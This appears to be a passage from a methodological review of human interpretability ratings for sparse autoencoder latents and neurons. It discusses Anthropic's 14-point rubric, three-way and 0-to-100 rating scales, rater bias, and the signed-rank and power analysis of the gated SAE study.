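For output effects, the legal latent earns 3 points if the tokens it promotes are all like "F.2d" and "Cir.". The separation point is for lists that are mostly right. Suppose "F.2d", "Cir." and "U.S.C." have effects of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, and the next token is "banana" at 0.3. A network that stores many concepts in few neurons can hardly promote one group of tokens without slightly affecting unrelated ones, so the weak "banana" effect is probably noise, and the annotator gives the point. If "banana" has an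 effect of 1.25, the annotator withholds the point because the latent promotes it as strongly as the legal tokens.

Bricken and colleagues saw such a gap for the Arabic latent. Its output effects formed a large peak at zero and a much smaller one far to the right, which seemed to consist of Arabic characters and tokens that help to build them. Their base64 latent had a more gradual transition, which is reasonable. The token "fr" occurs in base64 strings but is also a common abbreviation for French, so the model should be cautious about promoting it. A latent with a clear meaning can therefore fail to get the rubric's point for separation.

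The rubric scores specificity because an explanation can fit the examples just by being vague. An annotator could describe any latent as "written text" and find every example consistent. "Legal citations" should score higher than "text about the law", and "citations of federal appeals cases" perhaps higher still.

### Why the maximum is 14

The five maxima add up to 15, but no latent can score 15. The separation point is available only if some output effects didn't fit, and in that case the output effects item can't be a perfect 3. Together, the two items give at most 3 points, either as 3 + 0 or as 2 + 1:

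$$3 + 5 + \max(3+0,\; 2+1) + 3 = 14.$$

A latent with a few weak stray tokens in its list therefore gets the same total as one with a perfect list. This is reasonable if the stray tokens are noise. It also makes the total depend less on how many tokens the page lists. For the same latent, a list of ten may stop before the noise begins and score 3 + 0, while a list of fifty includes some noise and scores 2 + 1.

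Adding the points this way is harder to defend at lower scores, because a list that mostly fails to fit but has a clear gap earns 2 points (1 + 1), the same as a list that mostly fits but has no gap.

### Two latents with 11 points

Two latents can get the same total score for different reasons. For example, one hypothetical latent fires only on the word "harbour", in every kind of text, but the tokens it promotes are unrelated fragments. Another fires on quantities in recipes and occasionally in chemistry papers, and it promotes "tablespoons", "grams" and "cups".

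| Latent | Confidence | Activations | Output effects | Separation | Specificity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Harbour" | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Recipe quantities | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 11 |

Someone who wants to detect a topic in text would prefer the "harbour" latent, which activates only on that word, while someone who wants to change what the model writes would prefer the recipe latent, because only its list suggests that switching it on would have a predictable effect. Both latents score well above 8, and their totals don't show this difference.

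3 + 5 + 0 + 0 + 3 is also normally the best score a latent from a randomised model can get. Bricken and colleagues inspected the latents of their shuffled model without blinding and also scored some of them by hand on the rubric, though they don't state whether Jermyn was blind to this group. The scores fell into two clusters, one at 0 and one above 0 but still below the trained model's latents. The upper cluster was lower than the trained model's because shuffling the weights makes the output effects meaningless, so those items scored zero.

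The team's automated test of activations, in which Claude predicts where a latent fires from an explanation, gave the opposite ranking. The shuffled model's latents had a higher median score than the trained model's, since many of them fire on a single token and are easy to predict. A points rubric without output effects could therefore also have given high scores to latents that reflect the text more than the model. The organisers can keep this distinction visible by publishing two subtotals, one out of 11 for confidence, activations and specificity, and one out of 3 for output effects and separation. The "harbour" latent would score 11 and 0, and the recipe latent 8 and 3.

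A score of 12 requires some support from output effects, because the other items add up to only 11. It doesn't guarantee that the rater was confident, since an interval scored 1 + 5 + 3 + 0 + 3 also reaches 12. Bricken and colleagues describe the median latent interval as one with a confident, specific and consistent hypothesis that made sense of the outputs. That is the natural reading of a 12, but only the separate item scores could confirm it.

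### When the annotator has no hypothesis

An annotator who can't form an interpretation scores all five items 0, because there is nothing to be confident about and nothing for the examples to fit. A latent that almost makes sense can therefore score many points more than one that makes none. Suppose one annotator gives up on a difficult latent after a minute and scores it 0, while another keeps looking and finds a plausible theme worth 7 points (1 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 2). On a yes/no scale, both would probably have answered "no".

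Differences in annotators' effort can bias the comparison between latents and neurons. An annotator who recognises a neuron's page by its dense shading may expect to find nothing and stop early, and the unit then scores 0. The rubric is therefore most sensitive to effort where blinding is weakest. Instructing annotators to spend at least three minutes on a page before scoring 0 would reduce the problem.

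Zeros also distort the summary figures. Suppose every unit in two arms of 100 scores either 0 or 12. If 48 units in one arm and 52 in the other score 0, the medians are 12 and 0, but the means are 6.2 and 5.8. The gap that Bricken and colleagues found was surely larger than this, but medians of 0 and 12 can't show by how much. The organisers should report the share of units for which the annotator formed a hypothesis and, separately, how well those hypotheses scored.

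The rubric also doesn't define what counts as a hypothesis. One neuron in the same study responds to four kinds of text, and an annotator might describe it as "academic citations, dialogue, HTTP requests or Korean". All its examples would fit, and the annotator could award 3 points for confidence, 5 for activations, 1 for output effects and 1 for specificity, a total of 10, even though the neuron has no single meaning. Jermyn evidently didn't score neurons this way, because their median score was 0. Anyone who reuses the rubric should add a rule that an interpretation must name one theme.

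### Grading one's own explanation

Jermyn wrote each interpretation after seeing the unit's examples and then rated how well the examples fit it. Anyone doing this will replace an interpretation that fits badly, so the activations score partly measures how inventive the annotator is. With twenty passages and enough time, a person can often find a description that covers most of them.

The output effects have the same weakness, because the annotator used them to form the interpretation and then awarded it points for agreeing with them. They could have been a separate check if the annotator had written the explanation from the texts alone.

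Bricken and colleagues tested Claude more strictly, giving it one set of examples for writing an explanation and a different set for testing that explanation. For output effects, Claude saw the ten most promoted tokens when writing the explanation, then had to recognise others from further down the list. A human study can copy this by having one person write the explanation from half the passages and a second person score it on the rest.

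*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses this kind of division of labour for parts of circuits rather than SAE latents. Language models wrote hypotheses about what each part does and plans for testing them. Two computer science graduate students independently rated each plan as sound, partial or unsound. They didn't know which model had written it, and the interface shuffled the models' labels. They also had representative examples for every score level. The 2023 rubric describes only the ends of each range, so two annotators who agree about a latent might still differ over whether its specificity is a 2 or a 3.

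Adding confidence to the total is also a problem because confidence depends on the annotator as well as the latent. Someone who plays tennis but has never studied chemistry may give 3 for confidence to a latent for tennis scores and 1 to an equally clean latent for reaction mechanisms. If one arm has more latents for technical subjects, an annotator who has not studied those subjects may give it a lower total even if its latents are just as clean. *ICA Lens* (2026), which uses a different method to split up a model's activity, has the annotator record confidence separately from the label.

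### Points for narrowness

Larger dictionaries tend to split one broad latent into several narrow ones. Bricken and colleagues trained a larger dictionary with over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context. Their main dictionary, with 4,096 latents, has three for base64 text, one of which fires on single digits. "Base64 text" might score 2 for specificity, and "digits in base64 text" might score 3. An arm can thus gain a point per latent just because its dictionary is larger, which makes the rubric a poor way to compare dictionaries of different sizes.

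A narrow explanation can also score well by luck. If all the passages for the legal latent happen to come from the Supreme Court, the annotator can write "Supreme Court citations" and gain the extra specificity point without losing points on activations. The team's published displays show only four tokens on either side of the selected one. If Jermyn worked from the same displays, he had nine tokens from which to decide whether "the" belonged to physics or to mathematics.

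The 2023 rubric has no item for sensitivity, which is whether the latent also fires on other text that fits the explanation. The forum post *automating interpretability with agents 2* suggests that such failures are common. In a check of explanations for 50 latents, 19 failed at least one criterion. Seven of these lacked sufficient sensitivity, and another seven missed that the latent was mainly about the model's output. Raters could catch the second problem with the rubric, which has an item for explanations that ignore the output.

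### 412 scores from 162 units

The 162 latents and neurons had 11 intervals each, or 1,782 in total. Jermyn scored about 23% of these, an average of 2.5 per unit. Scores from the same unit are not independent, because its intervals share an interpretation.

A latent's interval scores probably share most of their points too. Confidence, output effects and specificity all concern the latent as a whole, and only the activations item depends on the examples in the interval. If Jermyn carried the other ratings over from one interval to the next, a latent with full marks on them got at least 9 points in every interval. An interval in which no example fitted would then score 9, which is above the mark for "quite interpretable", and the failure would be visible only in its zero out of five for activations.

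The sharing also reduces how much the 412 scores can tell us. If scores from the same unit have a correlation of $\rho$ and each unit supplies $m$ scores, the effective number of independent scores is roughly

$$\frac{412}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With $m = 2.54$ and $\rho = 0.8$, this gives an effective sample size of about 184, so error bars based on 412 would be about a third too short. If every interval of a unit got the same score, the effective sample size would be 162, the total number of latents and neurons. The text doesn't give separate counts for the two.

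### How much readers could check

When the paper appeared, one reader in an online discussion called the description of the scoring vague and asked for more information. The reader accepted that latents were far easier to interpret than neurons but was unsure how useful the interpretations were in absolute terms. The appendix partly answers the first complaint by printing the rubric. The doubt about usefulness is harder to resolve because the team's subjective mark of 8 is the only link between the points and ordinary language.

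Bricken and colleagues published their displays and suggest that readers sort the latents in random order and repeat the experiment. Those readers will know which pages show latents, so this checks the interpretations more than the blind comparison. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whose comments accompany the paper, trained his own SAE on another one-layer model and found that "a significant fraction" of its latents were interpretable. That supports the general claim, but he doesn't report rubric scores to compare with the 12.

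### The rubric that followed

In Anthropic's next large study, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) kept only part of the scheme. They trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, and rated individual activations on a single scale that they called specificity. The examples below are invented, for a latent described as "court citations".

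| Score | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The description is irrelevant to the whole passage | A highlighted word in a recipe |
| 1 | It relates to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text | "Tuesday" in a news report about a trial |
| 2 | It relates loosely to the highlighted text, or to the text near it | "held" just after a citation |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the highlighted text | "U.S." in "410 U.S. 113" |

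The rater was a language model, Claude 3 Opus, which scored roughly 1,000 activations for each of four latents. The team checked some of the scores by hand. It chose these latents because their interpretations were straightforward, and doesn't present them as typical. Strong activations all scored as highly consistent with the descriptions, and scores fell as activations weakened. In a separate comparison on the same scale, randomly chosen latents were significantly more specific than neurons from the preceding layer.

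People also inspected 50 random latents and 50 random neurons. They judged the neurons much less interpretable, typically because a neuron fired in several unrelated contexts. Templeton and colleagues don't describe any blinding for this inspection.

The 2024 scale shares its name with the 2023 specificity item but measures something closer to the activations item. The 2023 specificity item measures how narrow the interpretation is, while the 2024 scale measures how well the text fits it, so the two can favour opposite explanations. "Supreme Court citations" scores higher than "legal text" on the 2023 item because it is narrower. On the 2024 scale, a highlighted token in a citation of a statute would get 3 under "legal text" but perhaps 2 under "Supreme Court citations". A rater who uses only the 2024 scale can therefore raise a latent's score by describing it more vaguely. The 2023 rubric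 offset this by also giving points for narrowness.

Templeton and colleagues dropped confidence from the scoring and tested output effects with experiments instead of scoring them. They fixed a latent's activation at an artificial value and watched what the model wrote. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They treat specificity and influence on behaviour as separate claims, so a latent like the invented "harbour" one could pass on specificity and fail on influence, and the failure would not be hidden in a total score.

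Scoring single activations also shows where in the activation range an explanation stops working. *Scaling Monosemanticity* plots the scores against activation strength, but this doesn't settle what to call a latent whose weak activations fit the explanation badly. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* compares naming a latent after its strongest examples to calling water "the drowning liquid".

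People could use the 2024 scale as well. One person would write the explanation, and another would score 20 new passages against it, drawn from the whole range of activation strengths but shown without them. At ten seconds a passage, 60 latents would take a rater a little over three hours. Someone who doesn't know how well each explanation scored would still need to rate separately how narrow it is.

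## Three-way and 0-to-100 ratings, and how to record doubt

Raters using Anthropic's 14-point rubric make five judgments per latent. Other teams have asked for one answer, either a word ("yes", "maybe" or "no") or a number from 0 to 100. A single answer takes less time, but the rater has to combine several judgments in it, and the wording of the question affects which ones she includes.

### Two questions with the same three answers

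In the gated SAE study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked each rater whether there was "an explanation of the feature's behavior, in particular for its highest activating examples". The rater entered the explanation, if she had one, and chose "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". The JumpReLU study offered the same answers, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues say its set-up closely follows the earlier one. But its raters saw examples from the full range of activations and judged whether the latent "is mostly monosemantic based on the information provided", that is, whether it mostly has one meaning.

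A rater can answer the two questions differently for the same latent. Suppose a latent has a maximum activation of 10 and fires above 6 only on times in tide tables. Below 6, it fires on oven temperatures, house numbers and the word "high" in any context. The page shows 20 passages spread evenly over the activation range, and 8 of them are tide tables. A rater using the gated study's question can write "times in tide tables" and answer "Yes", because this explains the strongest examples. On the JumpReLU question she should answer "No", because the other 12 passages have nothing to do with tides.

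Whether a latent has an explanation and whether it is monosemantic can also have different answers when the latent has two clear meanings. If half its strongest examples are tide tables and half are knitting patterns, a literal-minded rater could accept "tide tables or knitting patterns" as an explanation, though nobody would call the latent monosemantic. Conversely, a latent may respond to one pattern that a rater sees at once but can't put into words. She could call it monosemantic and still have no explanation to enter.

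The shares of "Yes" answers in the two studies are therefore not comparable, but each study can compare its own arms. The JumpReLU wording suits comparisons of SAE designs that differ in their weak activations, since the gated wording directs raters away from those activations. However, the JumpReLU wording leaves "mostly" undefined. Replacing "mostly" with a number, such as the 80% in the softmax linear unit study, would remove much of the guesswork. It would also keep raters from hedging twice, as they do when they answer "Maybe" to a question that already contains "mostly".

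### What "maybe" can mean

A rater may choose "maybe" because she doubts her own judgment, because only some of the examples fit, or because her explanation fits all of them but is too vague to be useful. The table records one rater's opinions of five invented latents in three ways. In the yes/no column, she follows the 80% rule and then states how sure she is of her answer.

| Latent | What the rater thinks | Yes/maybe/no | Yes/no and confidence | 0 to 100 |
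|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court citations | All 20 passages fit | Yes | Yes, sure | 95 |
| Reaction mechanisms | All 20 seem to fit, but she never studied chemistry | Maybe | Yes, unsure | 50 |
| Rhyming couplets | 12 fit, and the other 8 are clearly unrelated | Maybe | No, sure | 60 |
| "Formal writing" | All 20 fit, but so would half the text in the sample | Maybe | Yes, sure | 40 |
| No theme | She looked for two minutes and found nothing | No | No, sure | 5 |
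| Summary | | 1 yes, 3 maybe, 1 no | 3 yes, 2 no | Average 50 |

The three "maybe" answers call for different responses. Someone who knows chemistry could quickly settle the one about reaction mechanisms. A second rater would not help with the couplets, because the first already knows that the latent does two things. "Formal writing" needs a test on passages where the latent does not activate, which would show that the explanation is too broad.

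A separate confidence answer distinguishes the chemistry latent from the poetry latent, but it is the same for "formal writing" and "court citations". To separate those two, the organisers also need to ask how narrow each explanation is. The 0-to-100 scale gives every latent a different number but doesn't record the reasons. Another rater with the same opinions of the latents might dislike vagueness less and put "formal writing" at 70.

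In the transcoder study, the raters called 8 of 50 latents from each dictionary possibly interpretable. The two groups of eight could still differ in a way that matters a good deal when choosing between the dictionaries. One could consist of latents about difficult technical subjects and the other of latents with two meanings.

Raters also differ in how readily they commit to a definite answer. In the gated study, labels for Gemma-7B latents varied between raters by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), though the evidence for Pythia-2.8B was weaker (p = 0.13). Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that the labelling still has a significant subjective component. Some of that subjectivity may come from doubt about the latents, and some from disagreement about what the middle answer is for.

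### Asking for confidence separately

A confidence question works best if it is about the rater's verdict rather than the latent. Raters asked "How clear is this latent?" may just repeat their rating. Asking "How likely is it that another careful rater would give the same answer?" adds new information, which the organisers can check wherever two people rate the same page.

Suppose she answers "90%" on 20 pages, and the second rater agrees with her on 14 of them. She was overconfident. The Brier score measures by how much. If $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 when the raters agree and 0 when they don't, the score is the average of $(p-o)^2$, and lower is better. Here it is

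$$\frac{14\,(0.9-1)^2 + 6\,(0.9-0)^2}{20} = 0.25,$$

which is what she would have scored by answering "50%" every time. Her confidence on these pages is no use for deciding which verdicts to trust.

If a rater's confidence tracks agreement, it can save work. With 200 latents and 30 low-confidence verdicts, a second person needs to check only those 30 pages. The organisers have to set the threshold in advance and apply it to every arm, or one arm will get more second reviews than the other. They should also let a rater mark a page as outside her knowledge, and publish how often this happened in each arm. Dropping those pages would favour an arm with many obscure technical latents, because its hardest pages would not be counted.

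A study that keeps the three-way answer can show raters who click "maybe" a short list of reasons: "I'm not sure", "it fits only some examples", "my explanation is too broad". Choosing one takes a second or two and records why the rater answered "maybe". Unlike the separate question, the list doesn't record doubt behind a "yes" or a "no".

### Crowdworkers and the 0-to-100 scale

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, had people rate units of Pythia-70M from 0 to 100 for interpretability and for semantic complexity. Each page began with the tokens on which the unit was most active and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the team switched it off. Example passages followed, with darker blue for higher activations. At the bottom, the annotator wrote a description of the unit and entered the two ratings.

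Some of the latents and neurons were chosen at random, and others came from circuits for two tasks. In the agreement task, the model has to match a verb to its subject across an intervening clause, so "The athlete that the managers like" should continue with "does", not "do". In the biography task, a classifier built on the model has to tell professors from nurses. For each task, the team chose the 30 units with the largest estimated effect on the answer. The table gives the average interpretability ratings.

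| Units | Neurons | SAE latents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.6 | 52.8 | 20.2 |
| Agreement task | 30.2 | 62.3 | 32.1 |
| Biography task | 36.0 | 81.5 | 45.5 |

Latents scored higher than neurons in every row. Selecting units for their effect on a task barely changed the ratings of neurons, but it raised those of latents by about 10 points in one task and 29 in the other. The biography figure is probably high partly because many latents in that circuit detect gendered pronouns or names, which anyone can recognise. The figure for a typical latent is 52.8.

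An average of 52.8 could come from a dictionary in which half the latents score near 100 and half near 5, or from one in which every latent scores near 50, so it doesn't mean that people could interpret 53% of the latents. Only the distribution of ratings would distinguish these cases. Marks and colleagues give the averages without margins of error. If ratings varied from unit to unit with a standard deviation of 25, and every row had 30 units, the standard error of a difference between two rows would be about 6.5 points. The gap between random latents and random neurons would then be three standard errors, but the gap between random latents and those from the agreement task would be only one and a half, which is weak evidence of a difference.

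The comparison with neurons may also favour latents more than it appears to, because Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any single number in an activity vector. That includes numbers in the residual stream, which has no true neurons. Comparing latents with MLP neurons alone would have been a harder test.

Their account of the ratings doesn't mention blinding, so a reader can't assume that the annotators didn't know which units were latents. Even hiding the labels might not have been enough. One neuron shown in the paper is positive on tokens that start with a capital letter and negative on many others, while a latent's activation is never negative. If the page showed negative values, an annotator who knew how SAEs work could have recognised it as a neuron.

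Marks and colleagues call their annotators crowdworkers, but they recruited them from the Slack channel of ARENA, a training programme in AI safety, and describe the channel's members as machine learning researchers interested in AI alignment and safety. They write that this choice "certainly influenced our results" and that a truly random sample of people would probably have given more variable ratings. More variable ratings would widen the margins of error. If the annotators shared a belief that SAEs work, however, that belief could shift the average ratings, and adding more annotators from the same channel would not reveal the shift.

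The published table doesn't include the complexity rating, but the rating is a good idea because it would flag single-word latents like those Heap and colleagues found in random models. It would also let the organisers compare the arms among latents of similar complexity. An SAE whose latents average 70 for interpretability and 10 for complexity may be less useful than one whose latents average 60 and 40.

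### Students rating an image model

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applied the yes/maybe/no scale to vision transformers, which process image patches much as a language model processes tokens. It trained SAEs on the residual stream at each layer and sampled 640 pages per layer at random from latents and neurons together for blind rating. Raters answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" with a brief explanation, and a "Maybe" counted as half a "Yes". Each page showed the images and the individual patches that activated the latent or neuron most, because a latent in an early layer may respond to a single patch, and the whole image then doesn't help the rater identify what it responds to.

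The authors did these ratings themselves, then checked for their own bias by recruiting 16 students through an online community platform. None had specialist knowledge of this kind of research. Each spent about two hours on the task and received the minimum wage. Both groups rated latents significantly more interpretable than neurons at every layer. The paper presents the scores as a plot of averages by layer.

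The agreement between the two groups makes the direction of the result more convincing than either group's ratings alone, because the groups had different reasons to err. The authors could have recognised latents and wanted them to win, while the students had no stake in the result and probably didn't know what a latent's page should look like.

The large number of pages is a strength. If half of the 640 pages at a layer showed neurons, the standard error of the difference at that layer would be about 0.04 on the 0-to-1 scale. But more pages take more time to rate, and the paper doesn't state how many each student rated. If the 16 students had shared out all the pages for 11 layers of one model, each would have had 440 pages and about 16 seconds per page, including time to read the explanation. The softmax linear unit study allowed one to two minutes per item.

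Rating speed matters most in the middle layers, where ratings were lower than in the early and late layers. The paper reports that latents there often stood for abstract things that take a lot of effort to recognise, such as the space between two objects or a vanishing point. A "No" after a quick look can mean that the latent has no meaning or that the rater ran out of time, and a three-way scale records both the same way.

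In a separate, larger task, the same paper sorted 6,600 latents into categories and split up what a rating study would call "No". It labelled a latent "polysemantic" if its patches or images fell into several distinct groups, and "uninterpretable" if no common pattern could be found. A rating study could record the same distinction with almost no extra work. A latent with two clear meanings may need a larger dictionary to split it, while one with no visible pattern may need a better display or may be noise.

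### The written explanation as a brake

All four of these studies asked raters for a written explanation as well as a verdict, which makes a careless "yes" harder to give. A rater who glances at twenty legal-looking passages may feel that the latent is obviously about law. When she has to explain it in writing, she notices that six of the passages are insurance adverts, and she either finds a better description or changes her answer. This works only if she writes the explanation before choosing a label, which is the order the gated study describes. If she has already clicked "Yes", she will tend to write something that justifies it.

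None of these teams had people rate the same latents without writing an explanation, so the size of the effect is unknown. A pilot could measure it by asking for explanations on a random half of the pages and including control pages of unrelated text in both halves. If raters accept 30% of the control pages without writing an explanation and 15% when they write one, the explanations are worth the extra time.

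In both DeepMind studies, raters wrote an explanation where applicable, so a "No" needed no text. A tired rater could therefore save half a minute by giving up and answering "No". Asking for a few words with every answer, such as "recipes, then court reports, nothing shared" for a "No", makes the effort more equal and records whether the rater saw two themes or none.

Written descriptions let the organisers find errors that ratings from 0 to 100 would not show. Marks and colleagues noticed that their annotators often described a latent by topic, such as "text about politics", when its tokens shared a grammatical property, such as being plural nouns. This habit may also have affected the scores, because latents in the agreement circuit track properties like whether a noun is singular or plural, and an annotator looking for a topic would find those pages confusing. Marks and colleagues suggest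 testing other versions of the instructions. One practice page with a grammatical latent might be enough to make raters look for grammar as well as topic.

Requiring raters to describe a latent in words can be too strict for images. The vision transformer study found that some latents had no concise description even though the patches made the pattern clear. Letting a rater write "clear pattern, can't name it" separates these latents from ones she didn't bother to describe. A second person can check her claim by asking her to pick out new patches that activate the latent.

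### Choosing a scale

A study with a finer rating scale needs fewer latents to detect the same difference, provided that raters can use the scale consistently. Suppose that, on a 0-to-100 scale, latents from one SAE design average 55 and those from another average 65, and that scores in both arms are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 30. The study needs about 140 latents per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level. If raters could answer only "yes" (above 60) or "no", it would need about 220. Adding a "maybe" for scores between 54 and 66 would lower that to about 190. The "maybe" range would cover 16% of the answers, as in the transcoder study.

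With 135 latents per design, the JumpReLU study would have missed a gap of this size roughly one time in three, if we ignore any gain from having each rater judge all three designs. A finer scale saves less if most latents are either perfectly clear or impossible to interpret, because a plain "yes" or "no" then records nearly everything the rater thinks.

Raters also use numeric scales differently. One may spread her scores from 5 to 95 and another may keep his between 50 and 70. If her scores for the two arms differ by 20 points and his by 4, the average gap of 12 mostly reflects her opinion. Practice pages with agreed scores of, say, 20, 50 and 80 help raters use the scale in a similar way. They are especially important with only two or three raters, because unusual habits don't average out in such a small group.

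For a small group, a yes/no question with a stated rule and a separate confidence answer is usually safer than an unanchored number. With a stated rule, raters can argue afterwards about specific points, such as whether 15 or 16 of the 20 passages fit. A survey of hundreds of latents across many layers can use yes/maybe/no, as the vision transformer study did, because speed matters more than the exact value of any one rating. The 0-to-100 scale is worth the extra time spent training raters when two SAE designs are close and the organisers can't have many more latents rated.

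## Turning ratings into a comparison

A study produces a sheet with one row per rating, listing the rater, model, layer, site and answer. The organisers use the key to add the arm to each row, then average the answers for each arm and subtract. The difference may be due to chance in which latents the script drew, so the analyst has to estimate how much chance could contribute before deciding what conclusions the difference supports.

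### Matching the ratings in pairs

In the gated study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues paired each rating of a gated autoencoder's latent with a rating of a standard autoencoder's latent, with the same model, layer, site and rater. This gave 75 pairs for Pythia-2.8B and 96 for Gemma-7B. They analysed only the difference within each pair, which largely cancels out a rater's strictness and a layer's difficulty. On Gemma-7B the answers did vary between layers (p = .003), so there was a layer effect to control for.

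Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide to testing language models, gives the formula behind this. If $A$ and $B$ are the two scores in a pair and there are $n$ pairs, the variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)}{n}.$$

The last term subtracts more when the two scores rise and fall together more closely. When both arms have the same variance and the scores correlate at 0.5, pairing halves the variance, the same reduction as doubling the number of pairs.

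Pairing can make a difference much easier to detect. McGill University's *The Wilcoxon Signed Rank Test (and why we drop the zeros)*, a set of lecture slides, has an example in which the same measurements give p = .427 as two separate groups and p = .000 (to three decimals) as pairs. Rating studies gain less from pairing because each pair consists of two different latents that share only a rater and a place in the model. For example, one may be about tides while the other has no clear subject.

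One Gemma rater judged two latents from each SAE, so there were two ways to form the pairs in each cell. A script should choose the pairing in such cases, for example by the order in which she saw the pages.

### The signed-rank test on eight pairs

Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted "No" as 0, "Maybe" as 1 and "Yes" as 2, so every difference between two ratings is a whole number from −2 to 2. They compared the two designs with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is based on the assumption that, if the designs are equally interpretable, a difference of any given size is equally likely to favour either one.

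Suppose eight pairs give the differences 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, −1 and 2, where a positive number favours the gated latent. The analyst ranks them from smallest to largest, ignoring the signs, and gives differences of equal size the average of their ranks. She then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. Zeros add nothing to either sum, but she has to decide whether to drop them before or after ranking.

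| Differences | Zeros ranked, then dropped | Zeros dropped first |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | Ranks 1 to 3, not counted | No rank |
| 1, 1, 1, −1 | 5.5 each | 2.5 each |
| 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Sum for the gated latents | 24.5 | 12.5 |
| Sum for the standard latents | 5.5 | 2.5 |

To get a p-value, she counts the possible combinations of signs for the five non-zero differences. There are 32, all equally likely if the designs are equal. Five are at least as favourable to the gated latents as the real result: the one with no minus signs, and the four in which the only minus sign is on a difference of 1. The p-value is 5/32, or .16, by either method.

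The two methods give different results when many pairs tie. Suppose that out of 17 pairs, ten tie, five favour the new design by one step and two favour the old design by two steps. Dropping the ties before ranking gives rank sums of 15 for the new design and 13 for the old, with p = .50. Ranking the ties with the other pairs and then dropping them gives 65 and 33, with p = .23. The ties raise every other rank by ten, so a two-step difference counts for only a little more than a one-step difference, and the new design's lead of five pairs to two has more effect on the result.

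In *Remarks on Zeros and Ties in the Wilcoxon Signed Rank Procedures* (1959), John Pratt proposed including zeros in the ranking, because dropping them beforehand can make weaker evidence look stronger. His example has thirteen differences: 0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 15, 17 and −18. With the zero dropped, the one-sided p-value is .017. Changing the zero to −1 weakens the case for a positive effect, yet the p-value falls to .013, because the extra value raises every other rank by one.

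Teaching materials still differ on how to handle zero differences. The McGill slides drop them, while a University of Minnesota course page gives them the lowest ranks because zero is the smallest absolute value. *On methods of handling ties in the wilcoxon signed-rank test* (1973) compared the efficiency of the two methods and found each better in some situations. Ties are common on a three-way scale, so the choice can change a borderline result, and the analyst should make it before seeing the data. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used Pratt's version.

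### What the gated study found

Across all 171 pairs, gated latents led by an average of 0.13, with a one-sided p-value of .060. If gated latents were no more interpretable than standard ones, a lead at least this large would occur by chance about six times in 100. A two-sided test, which also counts equally large leads for standard latents, would give a p-value of about .12.

The team found the interval around the 0.13 by bootstrapping. This method draws 171 pairs from the real ones with replacement, so some pairs appear more than once and others not at all, and averages their differences. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 90% of the averages as the interval. The team used a version that corrects for bias and skew. The number of pairs per site in the table follows from the study's design.

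| Ratings | Pairs | Average difference | 90% interval | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 171 | 0.13 | 0 to 0.26 | .060 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 75 | | −0.07 to 0.33 | .15 |
| Gemma-7B | 96 | | −0.04 to 0.29 | .13 |
| MLP outputs | 57 | 0.40 | 0.18 to 0.63 | .003 |
| Attention outputs | 57 | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 | .47 |
| Residual stream | 57 | −0.07 | −0.28 to 0.12 | .59 |

Neither model gives a clear result alone, but both intervals lie mostly on the same side of zero, and a test found no significant difference between the models (p = .95). Nearly all of the advantage comes from MLP outputs, where gated latents led by 0.40, while the other two sites show almost none. If that difference between sites is real, the overall advantage of 0.13 describes none of the three well.

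The MLP result comes from an appendix with many other tests. The paper reports 24 p-values about its human ratings. If the tests were independent and no effect existed, the chance of at least one p-value falling below .05 would be about 71%. A standard correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Correcting for the three sites raises .003 to .009, which is still strong evidence, but correcting for all 24 tests raises it to .07. The result is a good reason to run a new study on MLP outputs, but only weak evidence that gated SAEs are more readable there.

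### How many pairs it would take

The paper has no power calculation, but its interval is enough for a rough one. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so a half-width of 0.13 means a standard error of 0.079. Multiplying by the square root of 171 gives the standard deviation of a single pair's difference, about 1.03. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the study needs

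$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2 \times 1.03^2}{\delta^2}$$

pairs. With $\delta = 0.13$, that is about 390 pairs, more than twice as many as the study had. A two-sided test would need about 500. At a minute and a half per page, 390 pairs come to roughly 20 hours of rating, or under three hours each for seven raters.

With 171 pairs, a true difference of 0.13 would have reached significance only half the time. The study could reliably detect differences of 0.20 or more.

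The 0.13 is a noisy estimate, so organisers should instead size the next study to detect the smallest difference that would change which SAE someone uses. The MLP result needs particular caution, because an effect that stands out from several others is usually exaggerated by chance. A study needs only about 40 pairs to detect a gap of 0.40, but about 165 if the true gap is 0.20.

Extra ratings help most when they cover new latents. Miller splits the variance of an average score into a part due to which questions the test happens to contain and a part due to noise in the answers. In his example, a second answer to every question cuts the variance by a third, while twice as many questions would halve it. Rating an old latent again takes a person about as long as rating a new one, so beyond the small overlap needed to measure agreement, raters' time is better spent on new latents.

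### "At least comparable"

Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that they can't definitively call the gated latents more interpretable, but that the latents are "at least comparable". A p-value of .060 can't establish that, because it only means the study didn't show a difference, and a study with ten pairs probably wouldn't have shown one either.

The interval supports the claim better. Its lower end is 0, so the ratings give little reason to think that gated latents are worse on average. Its upper end is 0.26, so they could be noticeably better. The data are therefore stronger evidence against "worse" than for "equal".

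"Comparable" is a judgment because the paper doesn't state how large a deficit would still count as comparable. On the residual stream, the interval extends down to −0.28, which would be equivalent to 28 in 100 latents scoring one step lower. Someone who works only with the residual stream might not call a deficit that large comparable.

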